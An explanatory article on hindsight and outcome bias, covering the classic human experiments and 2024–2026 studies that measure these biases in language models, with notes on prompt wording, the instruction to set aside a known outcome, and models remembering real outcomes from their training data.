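# Hindsight and Outcome Bias in Large Language Models

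## What hindsight bias and outcome bias are, and how they are measured

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as having been more likely, or easier to foresee, because one knows that it happened. Outcome bias is the related tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, more highly when it turned out well than when it turned out badly. Psychologists have studied both for decades, and *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports more than 800 papers on hindsight bias alone. The paper opens with a malpractice suit in which a physician missed a tumour in an X-ray that looks clean to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray in which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it.

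Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now estimate how likely something was, grade the work of people and other models, and comment on whether somebody acted reasonably. They learned to do this from human writing, much of it about events whose outcome the writer already knew. To find out whether models also learned hindsight and outcome bias from this writing, researchers mostly use tests from two sets of experiments on people.

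### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first set of hindsight bias experiments in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It said that some 12,000 brave Gurkhas fought on ground that suited their raids, against British commanders used to fighting on the plains. One group read only the passage. This was the foresight condition, the control in which the judge does not know the outcome. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four were false. Every student then estimated the probability of each possible ending based on the passage.

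| Ending | Probability from students who read no ending | Probability from students who read that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an ending raised the probability students gave it, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and 10.8 on average. The report roughly doubled the ending's perceived odds. It also changed which facts students considered relevant. Students who believed the British had won gave the detail that British officers had learned caution from their defeats a relevance of 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who believed the Gurkhas had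 won.

The measure is a subtraction:

**hindsight shift = probability given in the hindsight condition − probability given in the foresight condition**

In the hindsight condition, the judge knows the outcome and assesses what was foreseeable before it. For the British victory, the shift is 57.2 − 33.8 = 23.4 points.

The students in the first experiment were not told to disregard the ending, so Fischhoff's second experiment gave eighty new students passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still rated the reported ending as more likely in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, which is not reliably less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending. Those who had read an ending overestimated the probability that these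 other students would give it, by 8.7 points on average.

Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same students tried to recall their predictions. When they believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Roese and Vohs call this the memory design. It is within-subject, meaning that each person answers in both conditions. The experiments with the Gurkha passage use the hypothetical design, which is between-subject, meaning that the researcher compares the average answers of separate groups. The two designs may measure different things. Roese and Vohs distinguish three partly separate levels of the bias: misremembering one's own prediction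 ("I said it would happen"), believing that the event had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it.

The size of hindsight bias in people is less certain than the experiment's fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, one of which succeeded. In the successful attempt, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between the conditions, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. Evidence for the bias is not limited to one set of vignettes, and Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) draws on a wide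 range of laboratory and real-world settings. But because the measured size varies between studies, any claim that a model is more or less biased than people should specify which people and which study.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcomes

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) asked participants to rate decisions and gave them the odds, which Fischhoff's students had to work out for themselves. Its best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man whose heart condition causes chest pain and keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty undergraduates rated this decision and others like it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and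 were reminded to judge the thinking behind the decision. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Here too the measure is a difference:

**outcome effect = mean rating after the good result − mean rating after the bad result, with the decision and the information behind it unchanged**

For the heart operation, that gives 0.90. The mean was 0.70 over the experiment's seven matched pairs, which are pairs of test items that differ only in the feature under study. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the effect.

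Readers of a medical case may suspect that the physician knew more than they do, so Baron and Hershey next tested gambles for money. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel decided the outcome, and the students were told that he knew nothing they did not. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. Across four such pairs, the gap between the two ratings averaged 9.91 points. When the man took the safe option, the outcome of the declined gamble did not affect his winnings, but students still rated him 5.03 points higher if it would have lost than if it would have won.

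In part of the last of their five experiments, a sound judgment of the decision is the opposite of a biased one. A fellow student draws a card from one of two decks, and a red card wins $20 for both him and the subject. One deck is half red and half black, and the mix of the other, the "mystery" deck, is unknown. The student draws from the mystery deck first, returns the card, and then switches to the ordinary deck. A red first card is evidence that the mystery deck has more red cards than black, so switching is a mistake after a red card and sensible after a black one. The student therefore reasons better in the version where both draws lose than in the one where both win. Yet when both draws won, 13 subjects became more willing to let him choose on their behalf and one became less willing; when both lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

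This experiment was also between-subject, and the design affects the size of the effect. In the first experiment, each student saw both versions of every case and gave both the same rating in 46.4% of the pairs. Many said they often did this because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) prevented this by giving each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart operation case. Decisions that ended well received an average rating of 1.78 and those that ended badly 0.68, a larger gap than the original one for this case. In the public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which collects the answers of more than 2,000 people to hundreds of questions, the averages for the same case were 1.66 and 0.88.

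Neither the replication by Aiyer and colleagues nor Baron and Hershey's original 1988 study had a condition without an outcome, so neither can show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. The replication's participants were also more willing than the 1988 students to say that outcomes should count. Asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they averaged above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some may have been thinking of the possible outcomes, which a good decision does have to weigh, and others may have disagreed with Baron and Hershey about what makes a decision good. The 44 who said that the outcome should not count still rated successes 0.75 points higher than failures.

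### When a judge ought to react to an outcome

A change in judgement after a change in outcome is not yet an error. Outcome sensitivity is the neutral name for any such change, and some of it is ordinary learning. Suppose a surgeon is equally likely to be of a type that succeeds in 90% of operations or of a type that succeeds in 60%. Nobody knows which. The surgeon operates once and fails. The better type fails 10% of the time and the weaker type 40%, so by Bayes' rule

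P(better type, given one failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

One failure should lower the probability of the better type from 50% to 20%, whereas a success would have raised it only to 60% (0.45 / 0.75). A judge who lowers a rating more after a failure than he raises it after a success may therefore be updating correctly.

When the patient agreed to the operation, both patient and judge knew only the two types and that each was equally likely, which put the chance of success at 75%. After the failure, the judge should think less of the surgeon and expect less of the next operation, but should not think less of the patient's choice.

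| Question put to the judge | Correct answer before the failure | Correct answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the surgeon of the better type? | 50% | 20% |
| Will the surgeon's next operation succeed? | 75% | 66% |
| What chance of success could the patient reasonably expect? | 75% | 75% |
| Was it sound to go ahead? | the verdict at 75% | the same verdict |

A judge who now says the patient should have expected 66% shows hindsight bias, while one who keeps the 75% but still rates the patient lower shows outcome bias.

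Baron and Hershey say that a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision if the decision maker had information the judge lacks. With nothing else to go on, a judge can reasonably suspect that a disaster followed from a bad decision. The result is no longer evidence once the judge has all the information the decision maker had. This is the reason for the roulette wheel, and for the stipulation in their fourth experiment that the physician who makes the decision never performs the surgery, which rules out inferences about the physician's surgical skill. The outcome effect in that experiment was 2.90 points on the 60-point scale, which is small but statistically reliable.

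In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that psychologists have been too quick to treat hindsight shifts as errors, and he gives two reasons why such a shift can be rational. First, a short briefing never contains everything a railway employee or a therapist knew at the time, so learning that the train derailed gives some evidence about the missing observations. Second, even a judge who has all the evidence may be unsure what it supports. In Hedden's example, you analyse data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives exposed people a 99.9% chance of the cancer and the other gives 0.1%. You think each version is equally likely to be right, so you estimate 50%. Then you learn that a particular exposed person got the cancer. You should now be almost certain that the first version is right, and your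 estimate of what the data supported all along should rise from 50% to about 99.8%.

Other authors defend the shift on similar grounds. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* defends it for people who are unsure what they used to believe. The legal scholar Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003) distinguishes hindsight about oneself from hindsight about other people, where outcomes have a rational use. Gerken's *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) replies that experimenters often know this already and design their studies to account for it. That seems true of Baron and Hershey, but less clearly true of Fischhoff's first experiment, and Fischhoff himself granted that a reader could learn something about colonial wars from how one of them ended. Hedden concedes that people may shift further than the evidence warrants, or for motives unrelated to evidence.

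The dispute affects the measure of hindsight bias more than the measure of outcome bias. When a question states that 8% of patients die, one patient's death gives the judge no new information about how risky the operation looked beforehand, so an outcome effect is hard to justify. When the judge has to estimate a probability from a paragraph of history, part of the shift after learning the outcome may be legitimate, and subtracting the foresight estimate from the hindsight estimate doesn't show how much.

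### What changes when the subject is a model

A researcher can put each question to a model in a fresh session. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used a separate call for every item in every condition. The choice between within-subject and between-subject designs then matters much less, because the same model serves in both conditions and neither answer can affect the other. The model has no memory of an earlier estimate to distort, so the "I said it would happen" level of the bias does not arise. The remaining task is the one from Fischhoff's second experiment, which is to reconstruct what one would have said. If the researcher instead asks both questions in a single conversation, the model can copy its first number from the text.

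Jhang's materials are everyday situations with two candidate outcomes each, and the shift is an average over both:

b = ½ × { [HI(O₁) − F(O₁)] + [HI(O₂) − F(O₂)] }

F(O₁) is the probability the model gives to the first outcome after reading only the situation. HI(O₁) is the probability it gives after reading that the first outcome happened and being told to set that aside and predict from the situation alone. The second bracket does the same for the other outcome. As with Fischhoff's false endings, averaging over both outcomes ensures that a positive result cannot come merely from reporting the likelier one. Jhang also included a condition in which the model reads that the outcome happened and is then asked the original question of how likely it is. The right answer there is close to 100%, so a rise from the foresight figure shows good comprehension. A carelessly worded hindsight prompt can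 be read as that original question, and the experimenter will then mistake comprehension for a large bias.

Statistical analysis needs more care with models than with people. If 700 people rate the heart operation, the spread in their answers reflects differences between people. If one model rates it 700 times, the spread reflects the randomness in how it picks words, and when that randomness is turned down, the 700 answers may carry little more information than one. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of how models respond to statements, three identical prompts produced at least one change of answer in 6.3% of cases, while three differently worded prompts with the same meaning did so in 10.5% on average. Repeating a prompt therefore understates even the uncertainty that comes from phrasing. Requesting several estimates at once does not help either. Jhang asked for five in a single reply and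 warns that they are not independent samples.

Effect sizes in standard deviations suffer from the same problem. Suppose a model rates the operation at about 2 after success and about 1 after death, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across repeats. Its outcome effect is 1 point, slightly less than the 1.1 points of the participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues. In standard deviations, the model's effect is 5, several times the human figure, only because its ratings vary so little across repeats. It is safer to compare raw points on the same scale, and to test the model on many different cases and wordings in place of many people. An outcome effect of zero also needs checking, because a model that gives every decision a 1 would show no effect without judging the decisions at all. The test should therefore include decisions that really are worse and confirm that their ratings fall.

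The model may also have seen the test in its training data. Baron and Hershey's paper is online, Aiyer and colleagues have posted their materials, and *Twin-2K-500* prints the heart operation case with its answer scale and the average human ratings. A model trained on such pages could reproduce the human gap because the pages describe it, or show no gap because they include the argument that there should be none. Jhang warns that this could affect the hindsight result, because the situations came from a public collection. New cases with the same structure reduce the risk, but they are not enough for historical passages, because the judge in the foresight condition must not know the outcome. Fischhoff picked a war obscure enough that his students would not know who won it, but a language model has very probably learned that the British did.

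## Probability estimates after a model is told the outcome

Two studies that tested language models directly for hindsight bias got different results, but they also asked different questions. In one, models from 2024 moved their judgements towards the outcome, as people do. In the other, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, most models moved slightly away from the outcome when the prompt asked them to set it aside, though their answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

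### Hindsight in a battery of thirty biases

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. They chose the biases mainly by how often management research mentions them. For each bias they wrote a control prompt template and a treatment template, which differ in the feature that should trigger the bias. GPT-4o then filled in the details for 200 managerial situations, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to go ahead with Phase 3 trials. This produced five tests for each combination of bias and situation, or 30,000 in total, including 1,000 for hindsight bias. Each model answered the control and treatment prompts in separate calls.

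The hindsight item follows a procedure from Biais and Weber's finance research. Both prompts describe a quantity and report, in words, what independent evaluators thought of it. The model then judges the evaluators' estimate on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt also gives the true value, which the evaluators did not know. The design resembles Fischhoff's third experiment, in which students who knew an outcome guessed the answers of students who did not.

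A model shows hindsight bias on this item if knowing the true value draws its answer towards that value. For such a case the study's general formula comes to

**score = (distance in control − distance in treatment) / the larger of the two distances**

where each distance runs from the model's answer to the true value. Scores lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the true value is 80%. A model that answers 40% in the control and 60% in the treatment has distances of 40 and 20 points, so it scores 0.5. A model that answers 70% and then 80% scores 1, although it moved only half as far. The score measures what share of the gap the model closed, so it is not comparable with the 10.8 percentage points of Fischhoff's students.

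All 20 models scored above zero for hindsight bias, which was among the stronger biases in the battery. The mean score was 0.33, compared with 0.01 for a baseline that picked options at random. GPT-4o scored 0.34. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.53, three times the score of Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.17). Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored lowest, at 0.12, but this is poor evidence of sound judgement because the model failed to choose any option in a third of its tests across the battery.

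A positive score on this item is not always an error, however. Suppose the evaluators called the quantity "high", and the word fits estimates of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% equally well. A sensible guess at their number is the average, 80%. Now suppose the judge is told that the true value is 60% and that evaluators of this kind come within 20 points of the truth. That rules out 90% and 100%, so the best guess falls to 70%. The distance to the true value shrinks from 20 points to 10, which gives a score of 0.5. The judge has made no mistake but still scores higher than the average model. Hedden's argument applies here because the true value is evidence about what competent people would have concluded.

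A simpler explanation could also be anchoring, the tendency of models to shift their estimates towards numbers they have just read, because the treatment prompt contains a number that the control prompt lacks. The battery tests anchoring by asking a model whether it would allocate more than some arbitrary percentage, and then how much it would allocate. The mean score on this test was 0.39. A hindsight item with an irrelevant number in place of the true value would separate anchoring from hindsight, but the battery has none. Malberg and colleagues established that 2024 models reacted to outcome information in the same direction as humans, but how much of that reaction was bias remains unknown.

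### Four questions about one situation

Jhang avoided both difficulties by asking the model for its own probability and by reporting an event in words. The situations come from a version of COPA, a public collection of everyday causes and effects, for which 25 to 30 native speakers rated how likely each effect was. Jhang used all 105 situations that ask about an effect, 15 to develop the procedure and 90 for the experiment. Each situation has two candidate outcomes, and sometimes both can happen. An invented example is "Someone leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a station overnight", with the outcomes "A thief takes the bicycle" and "The saddle is wet in the morning".

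For each outcome, the model answered four questions.

| Question | What the prompt contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The situation | The model's own estimate |
| Retrospective, with ignore instruction | The situation, the outcome, and a request to set the outcome aside and predict "from the situation alone" | The same estimate |
| Retrospective, without ignore instruction | The situation, the outcome, and the same retrospective question | The same estimate |
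| Repeated | The situation, the outcome, and the foresight question again | Close to 100% |

The repeated question checks comprehension, since the model should now use the outcome. In the notation of probability, with the known facts to the right of the bar, the retrospective questions ask for

P(outcome | situation)

and the repeated question asks for

P(outcome | situation, and the outcome happened) = 1

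Suppose a model puts the chance of theft at 30% in the foresight condition and at 100% after reading that a thief took the bicycle. The 70-point rise is severe hindsight bias if the model was answering the retrospective question, but correct reading if it was answering the repeated one. Jhang therefore scores answers to the repeated question by how far they fall short of 100%, averaged over the two outcomes, and calls this the confirmation error.

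Each situation needed 16 calls to cover every combination of two outcomes, four questions and two answer formats. This came to 1,440 calls for each configuration (a model at a fixed reasoning effort). The six configurations were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and at high effort. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published the hypotheses and set 5 percentage points as the smallest shift of interest.

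### With and without the ignore instruction

The table gives results for the format in which the model replies with a single number. Shifts are in percentage points from the model's own foresight estimates. Each shift without the instruction is the sum of two figures that Jhang reports separately, the shift with the instruction and the change from dropping it.

| Configuration | Shift with ignore instruction | Shift without it | Average answer to the repeated question |
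|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 | +9.0 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | −3.1 | 75.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | +46.4 | 94.0% |

With the instruction, five of the six configurations gave the outcome a lower probability than they had in foresight, and gpt-oss-120b's estimates did not change on average. People shift in the opposite direction, and the students in Fischhoff's second experiment rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher despite much the same instruction. The comparison is loose because Fischhoff's passages were about matters such as a colonial war, and the people who rated the COPA situations never answered the retrospective questions.

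Jhang had registered a test for a positive shift in four configurations, and none showed one. After adjustment for the number of tests, the upper bounds on the shifts were −1.23 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, −1.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and −0.29 and −2.42 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort. All four bounds are below zero, so chance variation between situations is unlikely to explain why the shifts are negative. Jhang treats the bounds as diagnostics, not confirmed findings, because the registered hypothesis was that the shift would be positive. The evidence is weakest for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort, where an ordinary 95% interval just reaches zero. All four average shifts are smaller than the 5-point threshold.

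An average near zero can hide larger shifts on single items. The average shift for gpt-oss-120b is zero, but its confidence interval of −2.8 to +2.8 points implies a standard deviation of about 13 points across situations. The same calculation gives about 6 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 22 for Qwen3-8B. Some of this variation comes from randomness in single calls. When Jhang repeated 96 of the single-number calls in this experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol returned the same number 70 times and gpt-oss-120b only 36 times.

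Removing the ignore instruction raised the answers of all six configurations, but by very different amounts. The increase was 54.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 49.6 for gpt-oss-120b, 48.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 11.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort, 3.93 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. Jhang formally tested only the two smallest increases, and both were statistically reliable.

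The registered tests exclude the largest effects for technical reasons. The study included Qwen3-8B only for descriptive analysis. For the other configurations, simulations based on the development items determined whether 90 situations were enough to detect effects around the 5-point threshold, and a large effect can fail this check if it varies a lot between items. The interval of 44.1 to 52.0 points for GPT-6.1 Sol leaves little statistical doubt that the effect exists. Someone who reads only the registered tests could conclude that the ignore instruction hardly matters, but it changed the answer by about 50 points in half of the configurations.

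A shift of 46 points is more than four times what Fischhoff found in people, and hindsight bias is probably not the main cause. Because no answer can exceed 100%, the model's foresight estimates must average 54% or less. If they average 50%, the retrospective answers average 96%, which is roughly what a model would give if it misread the question as being about whether the event happened. If the foresight estimates average only 40%, the retrospective answers average 86%, and a real bias is more plausible. The distribution of individual answers could distinguish misreading from bias, since misreading would produce a cluster at 100%, while a bias like the human one would raise most answers moderately.

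The effect of the instruction supports the same reading. In Fischhoff's experiments, the average shift was 9.2 points when students were asked to answer as if they had not known the outcome, and 10.8 points when they were not. Even without that request, students who had read that the British won gave a British victory a probability of 57%, so they evidently did not think they were being asked whether it had happened. The instruction changed GPT-6.1 Sol's answers by 48 points, an effect so large that it probably changes which question the model answers rather than only correcting a bias in its answers.

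Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, the two configurations that barely moved without the instruction, averaged about 75% on the repeated question, where the right answer is close to 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% every time. The two configurations seem to often estimate from the situation whatever the prompt asks, which protects them from hindsight bias but also makes them wrong when the outcome should count. More reasoning may strengthen this tendency. Between low and high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average on the repeated question fell from 94% to 76%, and its shift without the instruction went from +9.0 to −3.1.

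Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort is the only configuration whose results resemble people's. It recognised in most cases that a reported event had happened, and without the instruction it raised its retrospective estimates by about as much as Fischhoff's students did. That increase could still come from misreading some of the prompts. If its foresight estimates average 50%, answering 100% on fewer than one prompt in five and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the mean by 9 points.

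These figures also reduce the apparent conflict with the 2024 battery. Malberg and colleagues' treatment prompt is the control prompt with the true value added, so it most closely matches Jhang's retrospective question without an instruction to ignore the outcome. On that question, four of Jhang's six configurations also clearly moved towards the outcome.

### Possible reasons for the negative shift

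Jhang writes that the negative averages could have come from noise in the foresight estimates, the public origin of the situations, or the wording of the retrospective question, and does not choose among these explanations.

Noise is the least convincing explanation. Suppose a model's estimates for an outcome average 50%, but any single answer may be 45% or 55%. Over 180 outcomes these errors largely cancel, so they widen the confidence interval without moving its centre. Noise does cause a problem if a researcher sorts the outcomes by their foresight estimates. Unusually high estimates then tend to fall when the model is asked again, and unusually low ones tend to rise, whether or not the prompt reveals the outcome.

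Because the items are public, a model may have seen the situations in training, along with information about which effect is more plausible. A remembered answer would be available in every condition, so it would pull the foresight and retrospective estimates towards the same number and reduce the shift between them. This could explain why a model shows no positive shift. It could explain a negative shift only if memory affected the two estimates differently, for instance because the added text makes a familiar item harder to recognise.

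The wording of the prompts is a more likely explanation for the negative shift. Unlike the foresight prompt, the retrospective prompt reports an outcome and asks the model to reconstruct a prediction. Asking a model to predict from the situation alone may make it more cautious even when there is no outcome to ignore. The experiment has no condition that uses the retrospective wording without an outcome, so it cannot separate the two effects. If the wording lowered estimates by 5 points and knowing the outcome raised them by 2, the measured shift would be −3 even though the model had a small hindsight bias. A negative result in this design therefore does not rule out the bias.

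People's answers also depend on how they interpret the question. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had participants judge the probabilities of outcomes three times in a row. Estimates fell when participants were asked to judge in foresight after being asked to judge in hindsight, even though they had already learned the outcome. Salmen and colleagues argue that the communication inherent in the task influences hindsight judgements. This may matter even more for models, because the prompt is their only indication of what the experimenter wants.

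Models may also overcorrect when told to disregard the outcome, lowering their estimates by more than the outcome had raised them. If so, removing the instruction should eliminate the negative shift. In Claude Sonnet 5.5, removing it changed the shift from −3.2 to +0.8. In Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, most of the shift remained, going from −4.0 to −3.1. Overcorrection is therefore a reasonable explanation for Claude's result but a poor one for Gemini's, which the retrospective wording more likely caused. The comparison is uninformative for GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B because removing the instruction seems to have changed which question they answered.

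### Five estimates in place of one

Jhang mainly wanted to know whether a model's judgments improve when it gives five estimates in a single reply, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. The weighted average is the answer. The idea comes from research on people, which found that the average of several guesses by one person can be more accurate than a single guess. The table compares this format with a single estimate.

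| Configuration | Shift with ignore instruction: one estimate | Same shift: five estimates | Confirmation error: one estimate | Same error: five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | −2.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | −1.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 | +0.5 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +6.2 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
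| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 25.1 |

The five-estimate format moved the shift upwards in every configuration except GPT-6.1 Sol. Negative shifts moved closer to zero, but gpt-oss-120b, which had shown no average shift, developed one of 6.2 points in the direction of human hindsight bias. A method that reduced hindsight bias would not have had this effect. The format seems to raise retrospective estimates relative to foresight ones, so whether it helps depends on the model's initial shift.

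The registered tests confirmed the upward change in Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1.75 points) and in Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort (4.5 points). At low effort, Gemini's change was 1.6 points on the 89 situations with complete answers. It passed the test on those situations but failed once Jhang filled in the single missing answer with the least favourable value. The restriction to complete answers is also why this table gives −2.0 for Gemini at low effort and the earlier one gives −1.9. At high effort, Gemini's shift went from −4.0 to +0.5 when only the answer format changed, so the negative shift does not look like a stable trait of the model.

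Asking for five estimates mostly increased error on the repeated question. The error of gpt-oss-120b grew by 10.7 points, the only effect in Jhang's 45 registered tests of hindsight and three other kinds of bias that clearly exceeded its threshold of interest. The error of Qwen3-8B, which had no registered tests, grew by 19.1 points. The likely reason is that the right answer is 100%, the top of the scale, so any spread in the estimates pulls their average below it. For example, estimates of 100%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 85% with equal weights average 93.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's error, however, fell by 4.2 points. These results don't support the five-estimate format as a general remedy for hindsight bias.

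### Complete clinical timelines

*Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied how future patient data, which provide more hindsight than a one-sentence outcome, affect a model's judgement. According to Jhang's summary, the study compared clinical timelines and found outcome-dependent shifts consistent with hindsight bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a study of how AI agents learn from chance results, also cites it for shifts in models that see the complete timeline. These shifts resemble the human bias, unlike the negative shift that Jhang found with the ignore instruction.

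The difference in material could explain the difference in results, since a complete timeline can add far more information than the name of an outcome. For example, a patient may have a blood test on admission, with the result arriving two days later. In the full record, that result shows what was wrong with the patient on the first day. The model should use it to judge what illness the patient had on admission, but not to judge what the doctor could have known then. A prompt that doesn't specify which judgment is wanted can cause the same confusion as Jhang's retrospective question without the ignore instruction.

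An instruction to disregard the outcome is also harder to follow in a timeline. In the bicycle example, the model has to ignore only one sentence of the prompt. In a patient's record, later entries refer back to earlier ones, and a doctor writing a discharge summary selects the early findings that turned out to matter. A model could ignore every entry after the first day and still benefit from hindsight, because someone who knew the diagnosis chose the words that describe that day. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) looks for this kind of hindsight in tests of clinical AI agents, both in the simulators and in how the cases are constructed.

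Real records also make bias harder to measure because each patient has only one course, whereas Jhang could report both outcomes of every situation. The reported diagnosis is usually the one the early evidence favoured, so a model that raises its estimate may be moving towards what a better reader of that evidence would have said at the time. A cleaner test would cut the record off after the first day, add one sentence with a diagnosis, and vary that diagnosis between copies of the same record. A copy without the added sentence would supply the foresight estimate, as blinding does in practice.

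## When the model already knows how events turned out

Even when a prompt omits the outcome of a well-documented event, a model can often recall it from its training data. This knowledge is called parametric hindsight. It makes real past events a poor control condition, because the foresight estimate, which the model gives without being told the outcome, may already contain part of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

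In an invented example, a merger collapsed in 2019, and a careful reader of what was public beforehand would have put the chance of collapse at 30%. A model that has partly memorized the news estimates 70% in the foresight condition. When the prompt states that the merger collapsed, the model estimates that the chance had been 75%.

- true shift = 75 − 30 = 45 points
- measured shift = 75 − 70 = 5 points

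The experimenter would report that the model has almost no hindsight bias. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a contaminated estimate as a blend of an honest forecast and the remembered outcome:

**estimate = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome**

The outcome counts as 100% if the event happened and 0% if it did not, and w is the weight of memory. In the merger example, w is about 0.57. If the hindsight answer stays at 75%, the measured shift is zero when w is 0.64 and negative when w is higher. A measured shift of zero on real events could therefore come from an unbiased model or from a biased model that remembers the outcomes well.

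Fischhoff's false endings only partly solve this problem. Suppose the experimenter asks about both collapse and completion, and the model's foresight estimates for the two add up to 100%. Memory of the collapse raises the first estimate by 40 points and lowers the second by 40, so its effect cancels when the two are averaged. But this works only if the model treats both reports as true, and a model that has memorized the collapse can detect that the report of completion is false. Everyday situations such as Jhang's at least have no famous ending to memorize.

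Comparing a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end, also does not establish whether it remembers the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any of the answers. Four of the five still did reliably better on the questions that resolved sooner after the cutoff. Models know more about the world close to their cutoff, which raises their scores on earlier events just as memorised answers would.

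A safer reference is a model trained only on text from before the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used models whose training text stopped at a fixed date, gave each one only a calendar quarter, and asked whether US growth had been above 2%. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, where 0.5 is guessing, so a model that has not seen the outcomes can still beat chance through general associations with dates. Six of seven modern models still showed memory when compared with such a baseline on the same questions. A date-limited model could in principle also supply a clean foresight estimate, but these models have only about 1.5 billion parameters, and their estimates may be a poor guide to what a much larger model would have estimated.

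### HindsightBench: changing the date

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) audits models for parametric hindsight by varying the date information they receive. It uses 258 monthly snapshots of US economic data, each limited to figures published by that month. For each snapshot, the model writes eight hypotheses about where the market is heading. The prompt comes in four versions.

| Version | What the model reads |
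|---|---|
| Revealed | The data, the true date and other clues to the period |
| Date only | The data and the true date, without the other clues |
| Masked | The data, without the date or the other clues |
| Wrong date | The data, labelled with a date 66 months away |

For each version, Jia takes the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those of the 2008 financial crisis, and subtracts the share in 36 calm months. The date effect is this gap in the date-only version minus the gap in the masked version. It was 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 38.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Jia found a reliable date effect in all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 for which it could be measured.

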